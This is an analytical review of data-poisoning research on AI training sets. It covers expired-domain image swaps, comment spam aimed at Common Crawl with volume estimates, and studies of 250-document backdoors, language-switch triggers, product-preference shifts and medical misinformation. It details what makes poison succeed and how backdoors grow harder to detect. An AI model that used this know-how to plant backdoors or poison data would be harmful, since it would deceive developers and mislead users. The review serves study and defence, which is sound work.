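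Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, using public registration records to see when each domain was last bought. They had the original images for CC3M, and among domains hosting more than ten of them, they found one clear case, in which a speculator had bought the domain and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed temporarily and their original owners had re-encoded the pictures.

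Researchers compared the original release of LAION-400M with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This makes a large attack before August 2022 unlikely, at least on these two lists. It can't rule out a small one, because the researchers checked only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images, and a successful attack may need only 1,000 images. The search also came before the paper publicised the method.

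### Hash checks and the data they discard

The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a checksum that almost certainly changes if even one pixel of an image does. The maintainer calculates a hash for each image when first collecting it and publishes the hashes with the list. The downloading program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match the published hash.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning as long as the maintainer hashed the images themselves and the user checks the hashes. Neither was common in 2022. One version of LAION-5B came with a hash of each address and caption, which would stay the same if somebody replaced the picture. Two of the face datasets had image hashes, but hardly any of the popular programs for downloading them checked the hashes.

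Hash checks also discard a lot of good data, because websites resize, crop and re-encode their images. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M images from 2018 with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, 62% of the images still available, even though the researchers had found no poisoned images in the dataset.

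A perceptual hash measures roughly what an image looks like, so a resized copy usually still matches. But it offers little protection, because an attacker can design a harmful image with the same perceptual hash as the original. Publishing the images themselves would avoid the problem, but maintainers publish lists of links because they can't easily distribute the images.

During peer review for a 2024 security conference, the programme committee objected that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that this described "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". Their reply seems to me to describe practice better, since many developers will skip a defence that loses more than half the usable data, though the committee was right that the paper exposes no flaw in hashing.

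### Link lists in 2025 and 2026

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include SHA-256 cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular downloading program. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional too, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

| Link list | Protection for the images | Status as of |
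|---|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual Captions 12M, LAION-400M | SHA-256 hashes | 2024 |
| Re-LAION-5B, which replaced LAION-5B | MD5 hashes, calculated in early 2023 | 2024 |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only | April 2025 |
| Multimodal C4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | No hashes | 2024 |

COYO-700M is the clearest case of a list that remained exposed. In April 2025, its Hugging Face page, *coyo 700m*, had a column for a perceptual hash but none for a cryptographic one. The list is still easy to download, since the popular downloader's page on PyPI, a site for sharing software, listed it as an example in August 2026. Multimodal C4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper and still had no hashes by the 2024 version. Their maintainers may have added some since.

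LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. A defence against poisoning helped with the clean-up, because LAION had calculated hashes of the images in early 2023 in response to the work by Carlini and colleagues. It compared the hashes and web addresses with lists from child-protection organisations, which let it remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of the images (LAION, 2024).

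The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries, and users have to give their contact details to get it. According to Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, the site blocked a copy of the original list and directed users to the new one. In May 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page showed 1,781 downloads of the main English part of Re-LAION-5B over the previous month, so people still use it. That figure counts downloads of the list and doesn't show how many people then fetched the images.

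LAION writes that the hashes ensure no previously unknown image can enter a training set built from the links. This is true only for users who check the hashes and accept the loss of data. The hashes also date from early 2023, while LAION assembled the list in 2022. If LAION calculated them from a fresh download, any image replaced in between would pass the check.

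## Comments on ordinary web pages

Someone who comments on a stranger's website has much less control than someone who buys an expired domain, because the site's owner can delete the comment at any time and a crawler may never visit the page. But commenting is usually free, and it lets an attacker reach far more of the web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open text collection behind the Olmo 3 language models, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

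Those figures come from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, in which Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate how often a comment would reach a training set. They assume an attacker who can't predict which pages a crawler will fetch, or when, but can run the filtering programs that some developers publish.

### From comment to training data

Suppose a stranger leaves a comment under a recipe on a cooking blog. Before it can reach a model, the blog has to accept the comment, a crawler has to save the page, a program has to keep the comment when it extracts plain text from the page, and the developer's filters have to keep the resulting document. Graf and colleagues group these conditions into three stages and multiply their probabilities, a method they call HalfLife:

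inclusion probability = P(page accepts comments) × P(extracted text contains the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the stages before them.

For the first stage, the researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment features on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran a program that extracts the main text and discards menus and other clutter. Their comments were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, and the program kept 71.9% of them. They then applied the filters from Dolma 3, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

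Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%, about one attempt in 740. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured rates support the lower figure.

Earlier researchers found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 into the training data. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, of which 250 would survive. Graf and colleagues consider this volume well within the reach of automated commenting, but they don't estimate what it would cost.

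They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack sound bigger than it is. Common Crawl's December 2025 archive contains 2.16 billion pages (*December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), so an attacker would have to comment on about 73 million of them to reach 0.13%. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's share is of documents after filtering.

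It is unclear whether the 3.4% in the main text counts all pages with comments or only those that let people post without an account. A table in the paper's appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments from 100 archive files, of which 84,429 don't require an account. At the archive's average of 21,600 pages per file, about 17% of pages would have comments and 3.9% would be open to anyone. The 3.4% is much closer to the second figure. If it counts every page with comments, though, only about 23% of those pages would let an attacker post without an account, and the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000.

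### What the filters remove

The third stage is the biggest barrier after the shortage of comment boxes. It applies three filters in sequence, each to only the pages that the previous one kept.

| Filter | What it looks at | Pages kept | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Blocked addresses, length, repetition, symbols | 28.8% | 288 |
| English | Language of the page | 40.4% | 116 |
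| Quality | Score from a trained classifier | 47.1% | 55 |

All three filters score the page as a whole. A comment of a few dozen words under a long article changes the page's score very little, so it usually passes or fails with the article. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the researchers' comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

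Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found something similar with whole documents. They ran data from three published poisoning attacks through public filtering systems, alongside clean versions of the same documents. The poisoned and clean versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. Filters like these reduce an attacker's chances of getting text into the training data because they discard most of the web, and they would reduce a harmless commenter's chances in the same way.

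A comment's odds of passing the filters vary widely between developers. Zhang and colleagues also ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reproductions of the filtering systems behind three public text collections. The C4 system kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. The DCLM figure is very rough because it represents only about four pages, and pages with comments may be kept at a different rate from the average page. Even so, an attacker might need dozens of times as many comments to reach one developer's data as another's. Graf and colleagues list their reliance on a single filtering system as a limitation.

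They expect people who train models in languages with little web text to be more exposed, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data. They can't test this with their estimate, since the Dolma 3 filters remove non-English pages.

One real case suggests that estimates of this kind can be about right. Zhang and colleagues studied a website that traps crawlers by serving them endless machine-generated pages. Common Crawl had saved 36 of these pages in two of its 2025 crawls. The reproduced FineWeb system kept 3.0% of such pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would remain, and the researchers found one in the published FineWeb data. The evidence is only one page, and because its author owned the website, it supports the estimates for filtering but not those for commenting.

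Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on about 300 documents for each of four kinds of poison. Claims that one company or product was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of documents, backdoor triggers in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting could therefore disrupt many backdoors while leaving most plain false claims intact.

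### Why advertisements don't work

Common Crawl is unlikely to capture text that an attacker pays an advertising network to distribute across thousands of websites. The network chooses what to show when a page loads in a reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves the page's code without running it. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

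Other crawlers do run the code, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one of these. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the text of the page. Another 5.6% of slots did add text to the page, but it consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray bits of code, none of it written by an advertiser.

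The study excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner places directly. These might well reach a training set, but the advertiser would have to arrange them one site at a time.

### Whether the comment is still there when the crawler comes

HalfLife assumes that the comment is on the page when the crawler arrives. The researchers put their comments into copies of pages that Common Crawl had already saved, replacing comments that had evidently survived until the crawl. An attacker's comment would have to get past any bot protection and then stay up until the crawler's next visit.

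Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections on a site's server may make the 3.4% an overestimate. For ethical reasons, they posted test comments only on their own private installation of a popular blogging program, not on real websites. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments. The comments appeared in the extracted text, but the test doesn't show whether they would get past moderators or a spam filter.

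The missing factor belongs between the first and second stages:

inclusion probability = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is live when a crawler fetches the page) × P(extracted text contains it) × P(filters keep the page)

If half of the comments disappear before a crawler sees them, the attacker has to post twice as many. This multiplier depends on how long comments last and when the crawler visits.

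#### How predictable the crawl is

The timing of Common Crawl's monthly archives is roughly predictable, but the exact dates are hard to predict. Common Crawl lists an archive for every month from January to October 2026, but the crawls vary in start date and length. The June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), while the April crawl started on the 10th (Common Crawl, 2026). The July crawl took 19 days (Common Crawl, *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

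An attacker who knows a crawl's start date could still be wrong by up to two weeks about when the crawler will reach a given page. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023) describes how the organisation split its list of addresses into 100 segments and worked through them over 14 days, with the addresses shuffled inside each part of a segment. By comparison, the error for a Wikipedia article in 2022 was about half an hour.

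The crawler may also skip the page. When he gave the talk, Nagel put the number of known web addresses at 25 billion and the number that each crawl fetched successfully at 3 billion, or about 12%. Sites with more important links pointing to them get a larger allowance of pages. In one website owner's case, published in Search Engine Journal, the July crawl included 42 of the 97 pages on his site, and one of his articles appeared in only one of the last twelve crawls.

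Repeat visits depend on several things that an outsider can't see. Nagel, replying to Kim (2023) in *Question about the process of crawling*, explained that the factors include a page's score, whether it had changed on earlier visits, and a random factor. About 60% of the captures in crawls at that time were revisits. Common Crawl's chief technology officer later confirmed that the crawler visits pages less and less often if they seldom change. Common Crawl (2026) describes this as a way to free capacity for new pages.

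The attacker faces a trade-off between how long a comment stays up and how often the crawler visits the page. A comment on an abandoned blog may stay up for years because nobody is there to delete it, but the crawler seldom returns to a page that never changes. It returns more often to a busy page, where moderators and readers are also more likely to notice the comment.

#### A rough value for the missing factor

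*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) offers a way to combine the two uncertainties by treating the web as an urn of addresses. In each round, an address disappears, is sampled by the crawler, or remains unsampled until the next round. The same reasoning works for a comment.

Let *s* be the chance that a comment stays up until the next monthly crawl, and *c* the chance that a given crawl fetches its page. The first crawl captures the comment with probability *sc*. With probability *s*(1 − *c*), the comment is still up but the crawler has missed it, and the attacker is back in the original position. The chance *L* that some crawl eventually captures the comment is therefore *L* = *sc* + *s*(1 − *c*)*L*, which gives:

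*L* = *sc* / (1 − *s*(1 − *c*))

The table uses 12% for *c* and invented values for *s*.

| Chance that a comment lasts until the next crawl | Chance that a crawl ever captures it | Comments needed to get 250 into the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 6,900 |
| 90% | 52% | 12,000 |
| 50% | 11% | 59,000 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 480,000 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Paris and colleagues found that a single fixed chance of inclusion didn't fit Common Crawl well. A model with a core of sites that nearly every crawl includes and a changing outer shell fitted better. They studied whole domains, so their results don't give a value of *c* for individual pages. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can wait indefinitely and that the developer uses whichever crawl captures the comment.

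The table shows that the result depends heavily on moderation. The original estimate of 6,300 comments is too low by a factor of about two if nine in ten comments last a month, and by a factor of more than 70 if only one in ten does. An attacker gains little from timing the posts but a lot from finding places where comments stay up.

### Whether a short comment counts as a poisoned document

The figure of 190,000 attempts is based on counting any page with one surviving comment as one of the 250 poisoned documents. But a 37.5-word comment under a 1,000-word article makes up less than 4% of the document.

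The text around a comment may not matter much, because a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and a trigger and the harmful response to it could both fit inside one comment. But 250 comments contain only about 9,400 words in total, and Graf and colleagues didn't test whether that is enough. The 250-document result also concerns backdoors, while their training experiments tested whether a model would come to prefer one company or product to another. So the 190,000 attempts are an estimate of what it takes to place 250 comments, and the effect of those comments on a model is still unknown.

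### What happened to models trained on the comments

For the training experiments, the researchers chose three pairs of rivals (two carmakers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers). For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one side, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, and set the poisoning rate as a share of all tokens. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

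They tested each model twice, first as a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and again after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, in this case free of poison. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.01% poison |
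|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +1.8 | +5.5 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +3.1 | +5.3 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +4.2 | +2.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +2.3 | +3.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the largest base model chose the attacker's favourite 71.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Instruction tuning shrank this gap from 18.7 points to 3.3. The test used 20 exchanges for each of three pairs, so 3.3 points is about two exchanges out of 60 and could easily be noise. Raising the poisoning rate to 0.1% made almost no difference, with gaps of 19.0 points before tuning and 2.6 after.

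The style of the comments also mattered. The results in the table come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could filter out fairly easily. At a rate of 0.1%, the most natural-looking comments, which had no user or assistant labels, moved the largest base model by 18.2 points but had no visible effect after tuning (−0.3 points). The tuned model is the most relevant case for a chat product, but companies also build on base models and might tune them differently.

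At the same poisoning rate, the larger base models in the table saw more poison, which may be why they look easier to poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their scores shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the rates differed tenfold. This suggests that the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data, though the experiments weren't designed to separate the two.

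The attacker would also need far more than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, requires 520,000 poisoned tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,400 comments in the final data. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would need about 7.7 million attempts and 260,000 posted comments. The 0.01% rate that produced the 18.7-point shift would require ten times as many, or 2.6 million posted comments, before accounting for moderation.

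The study's two halves therefore describe attacks of very different sizes. The inclusion estimate makes it plausible that a determined attacker could get a few hundred comments into a training set. The training results show that comments can change a small base model, but this took a volume that would be hard to hide, and most of the effect disappeared after tuning.

### Treating comments differently from the page

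Graf and colleagues propose several defences but don't test them. The most direct is for developers to identify comments when they extract text from a page, then drop them or filter them separately. This works without detecting the poison, and a respectable article no longer protects the comments below it from being filtered out. The drawback is losing useful discussion, such as a reader's correction or an answer to a technical question.

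A second proposal is to flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight. This is cruder because it would penalise many good articles for having a comment box.

Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier, a bit like the holding period proposed for Wikipedia. But about 36% of the pages in the December 2025 archive were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, so there was no earlier copy to compare. If a comment survives another few months on an abandoned blog, that is also weak evidence that it is harmless.

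Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. One blogging platform runs about 85% of the pages with comments that the researchers found, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web at once. Owners can also instruct crawlers to skip comments, and Common Crawl follows such instructions. Nagel's slides give the example of a German newspaper that excludes its comment threads this way.

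## A few hundred poisoned documents among billions

The estimate of 190,000 comment attempts assumes that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, however much other text the developer collects. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. The difference between these assumptions matters most for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly web text.

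### An attacker with a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens per trillion. The attacker could write anything, but knew nothing about the model's design and couldn't choose when the documents would appear during training. The attacker also couldn't influence post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

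The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example conversations, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Result after post-training |
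|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish whenever the trigger appears | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt, which may be private | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | A preference for one product, or a false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
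| Jailbreaking | Compliance with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No measurable loss of safety |

They also tried the denial-of-service attack at lower rates. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

Every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned data made the attacks work. The distinction makes no difference for one chatbot, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when developers train on a hundred times more text.

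Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They multiplied an estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and got 0.27% of the whole dataset. That figure is too high, because 6.5% is the success rate of a single timed edit. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the attacker would have to replace the entire text of every article.

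### Holding the count constant

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Two members, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the 2024 study.

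They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. In each of these eight settings, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

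The attack was again denial of service. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a probability of 1%. The researchers judged the output noticeably degraded once the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

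The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the size of each training set gives the poisoning rate. The perplexity figures are approximate values from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% (1 token in 29,000) | 240 |
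| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% (1 token in 620,000) | 400 to 500 |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. The smallest model showed the weakest effect, although its poisoning rate was about 22 times that of the 13-billion-parameter model. If dilution had been the main influence, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the hardest to poison. With 500 documents the differences largely disappeared, and all four sizes finished with a rise of about 355 to 460.

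Within each run, the attack's timing also depended on how many poisoned documents the model had processed. The 600-million-parameter models started producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the run totalled 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The two largest model sizes needed only about 100 to 125.

The 2024 results fit this fairly well when converted from shares of the training data to token counts. In that study, denial of service worked with about a million poisoned tokens but didn't clearly work with 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 and failed with 168,000. The comparison is loose because the 2024 study used shorter documents and measured the effect after post-training.

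#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly. In a test where a trigger switched its answers to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

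"Near-constant" is a fair description, because clean data did have a small effect here. The researchers fitted this formula to the Llama results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so extending this one to much larger datasets is risky.

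### Where the poison falls during training

The training program groups examples into batches and adjusts the model's parameters once for each batch, which is called a gradient step. Someone who publishes a document can't choose its batch or whether it comes early or late in training. Souly and colleagues tested how much this matters using Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose creators had published copies saved at many points during training. These copies let the researchers restart training partway through and add poison. They used the backdoor that switches the output from English to German.

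#### Bunched or spread out

They started from the halfway point and varied both how often a batch was poisoned (every step, every second step or every fifth) and how much of each poisoned batch was poisoned text (10%, 25% or 50%). After the same number of poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong at every frequency, even though the models with rarer poisoned batches had seen far more clean text in between.

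When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data before the attack works. Putting a hundred poisoned examples in one batch produces only one such step, instead of the hundred produced when each example is in a different batch.

This helps an attacker on the open web, whose documents end up scattered anyway. At Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, a 260-billion-token run has about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random among them, the chance that at least two share a batch is only about one in five. So the attacker gets close to the most efficient arrangement without controlling where the documents fall.

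#### Early or late

The researchers also took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned data. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the model was no harder to poison near the end of training than about a quarter of the way through.

They had set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, to the same low value for all three. With Pythia's original learning rates, the model needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, though results from the earliest copy were noisier.

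Fine-tuning was more sensitive to the order of the data. Spreading the poison evenly worked best. Poison placed at the start mostly failed, because later training on clean data gradually removed the backdoor. Poison placed at the end worked well with at least 100 examples and a constant learning rate, but it failed when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many real training runs.

#### Fading under clean training

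Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but in pretraining it did so slowly. After Pythia had learned to switch language nearly every time, Souly and colleagues trained it on at least 1,700 more batches without poison. The backdoor's success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had arranged the poison. One version lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had kept more of it after 3,000 steps, so the researchers drew no general rule.

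In the copy poisoned near the end of training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training removed a similar amount. On such a curve, the first thousand clean batches remove much more than the next thousand. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this was soon corrected. A tester who tried a similar phrase would then be less likely to notice the backdoor.

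These tests cover only 1,700 batches, about 1.2% of Pythia's full schedule, so they don't show what would happen to a backdoor learned in the first tenth of training if no more poisoned examples followed. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate almost to zero.

When an attacker can't choose where poisoned documents appear in training, their order therefore depends mainly on the developer's schedule. If the developer shuffles everything together, the model keeps seeing new poisoned documents, which reinforce the backdoor until training ends. If the developer trains on raw web text first and saves carefully chosen text for a final stage, the model sees all the web poison early, followed by a long stretch of clean text. This probably helps the defender, though these studies didn't measure by how much. A developer may also repeat a favoured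 source, as many do with Wikipedia, and the model would then see each poisoned article several times.

### Why clean text may not dilute a rare trigger

Because a language model learns what tends to follow a given piece of text, the relevant documents for a backdoor are the ones that contain the trigger. If *p* poisoned documents and *b* benign documents contain the same cue, the attacker's share of the evidence about that cue is:

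local share = *p* / (*p* + *b*)

This formula doesn't include the size of the whole dataset. If the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, *b* is zero and the local share is 100%, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. The clean text has no examples of the trigger followed by something sensible, so nothing in it directly contradicts the poison.

This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, and it implies that clean training never weakens a backdoor. Clean text evidently does weaken backdoors somewhat, though indirectly, since every gradient step changes parameters that the backdoor may also depend on.

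Another reason, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example, which could roughly cancel out the dilution from the extra clean text they are trained on. The 600-million-parameter model did need more poisoned documents than the largest models before its backdoor appeared.

The two explanations make different predictions for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text. If clean text doesn't compete with the trigger, 250 documents should still be enough, but if the result depends on larger models learning faster, the small model should be harder to poison. The runs on half and double the usual data partly test this, since they changed the amount of text but not the model size. The number of poisoned documents still determined success, which favours the first explanation, but only over a fourfold range.

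Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on a mixture of poisoned examples and clean sequences of numbers, and measures how often they then respond in German. The rate never exceeded 2.0% in a run on poisoned examples alone, but it averaged 84.0% at the end of three runs that combined 50,000 poisoned examples with a million clean ones. The effect depends on the kind of clean data, since the rate was 0% when ordinary instructions and answers replaced all the number sequences. The result is therefore weak evidence about web text, but it shows that the number of clean examples isn't always a good guide to how much protection they give.

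### When benign text competes

An attacker who wants to change what a model says about a common subject has no trigger to separate the poison from everything else. Suppose the attacker publishes 250 documents falsely claiming that a medicine is safe in pregnancy. The model will also be trained on what doctors, regulators and patients have written about it. The table applies the formula for the local share to three targets, using invented numbers of benign documents.

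| Target of 250 poisoned documents | Benign documents on the same cue | Local share | Local share if the dataset grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger nobody else uses | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A rarely discussed medicine | 500 | 33% | 4.8% |
| High blood pressure | 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

For the second and third targets, more benign data does dilute the poison, because some of the new documents discuss the same subject. An attacker would have to keep up with the growth of the literature on that subject, but not of the whole web.

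In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

It would be fairer to compare the 0.001% with the Pile's medical text on the same topics than with the whole Pile, most of which isn't about medicine and so doesn't counteract the poison. The amount of that medical text varies by topic. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical concepts in the Pile, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. Most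 of the mentions come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which an outsider can't easily add large numbers of documents to.

This study doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because it concerns a different kind of target and reports the amount of poison as a share of the data. It does show that an attacker can shift a model's medical answers without controlling a majority of the text, so a larger volume of scientific literature can't be relied on to cancel out the poison.

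Belief manipulation in the 2024 study also took a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues spread the 0.1% of training data they poisoned over 100 comparisons of products or facts. If they divided it evenly, each comparison received about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice what Souly's team needed for a backdoor.

There is some evidence against the competition argument. In the comment experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, similar amounts of poison shifted brand preferences about equally, even though the poisoning rates differed tenfold. But the model with the lower rate was about eleven times larger, so faster learning could have made up for the extra competition. I think the argument is plausible, but none of these studies tested it properly by holding the model and the poison constant while adding benign text about the same subject.

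#### General damage to a model

The rate seems most important when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corrupted data and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. With *ε* for the poisoning rate and Δ for the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly followed a power law:

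Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

The constant *C* and the exponent *a* changed with model size and training length. For any positive *a*, a lower rate means less damage. In the simplest theoretical case, *a* is 2, because poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near the best setting for clean data the loss grows with the square of that distance. In that case, if the dataset grows tenfold while the poison count stays the same, the damage falls a hundredfold.

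The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models of this kind can't produce such exponents. They propose that rare but influential examples produce them. Their language-model runs compared poisoned and clean models trained on equal amounts of text, so a higher poisoning rate also meant a higher count of poisoned examples. The case that the rate matters rather than the count therefore rests partly on their theory. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and did not test backdoors.

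### The claim that 250 pages can corrupt any model

The experiments support the claim that 250 documents placed directly in the training data can make a model of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a rare trigger, when researchers test it before post-training. News reports made broader claims, such as the statement in TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* that this small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models regardless of their size.

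#### More complicated behaviour

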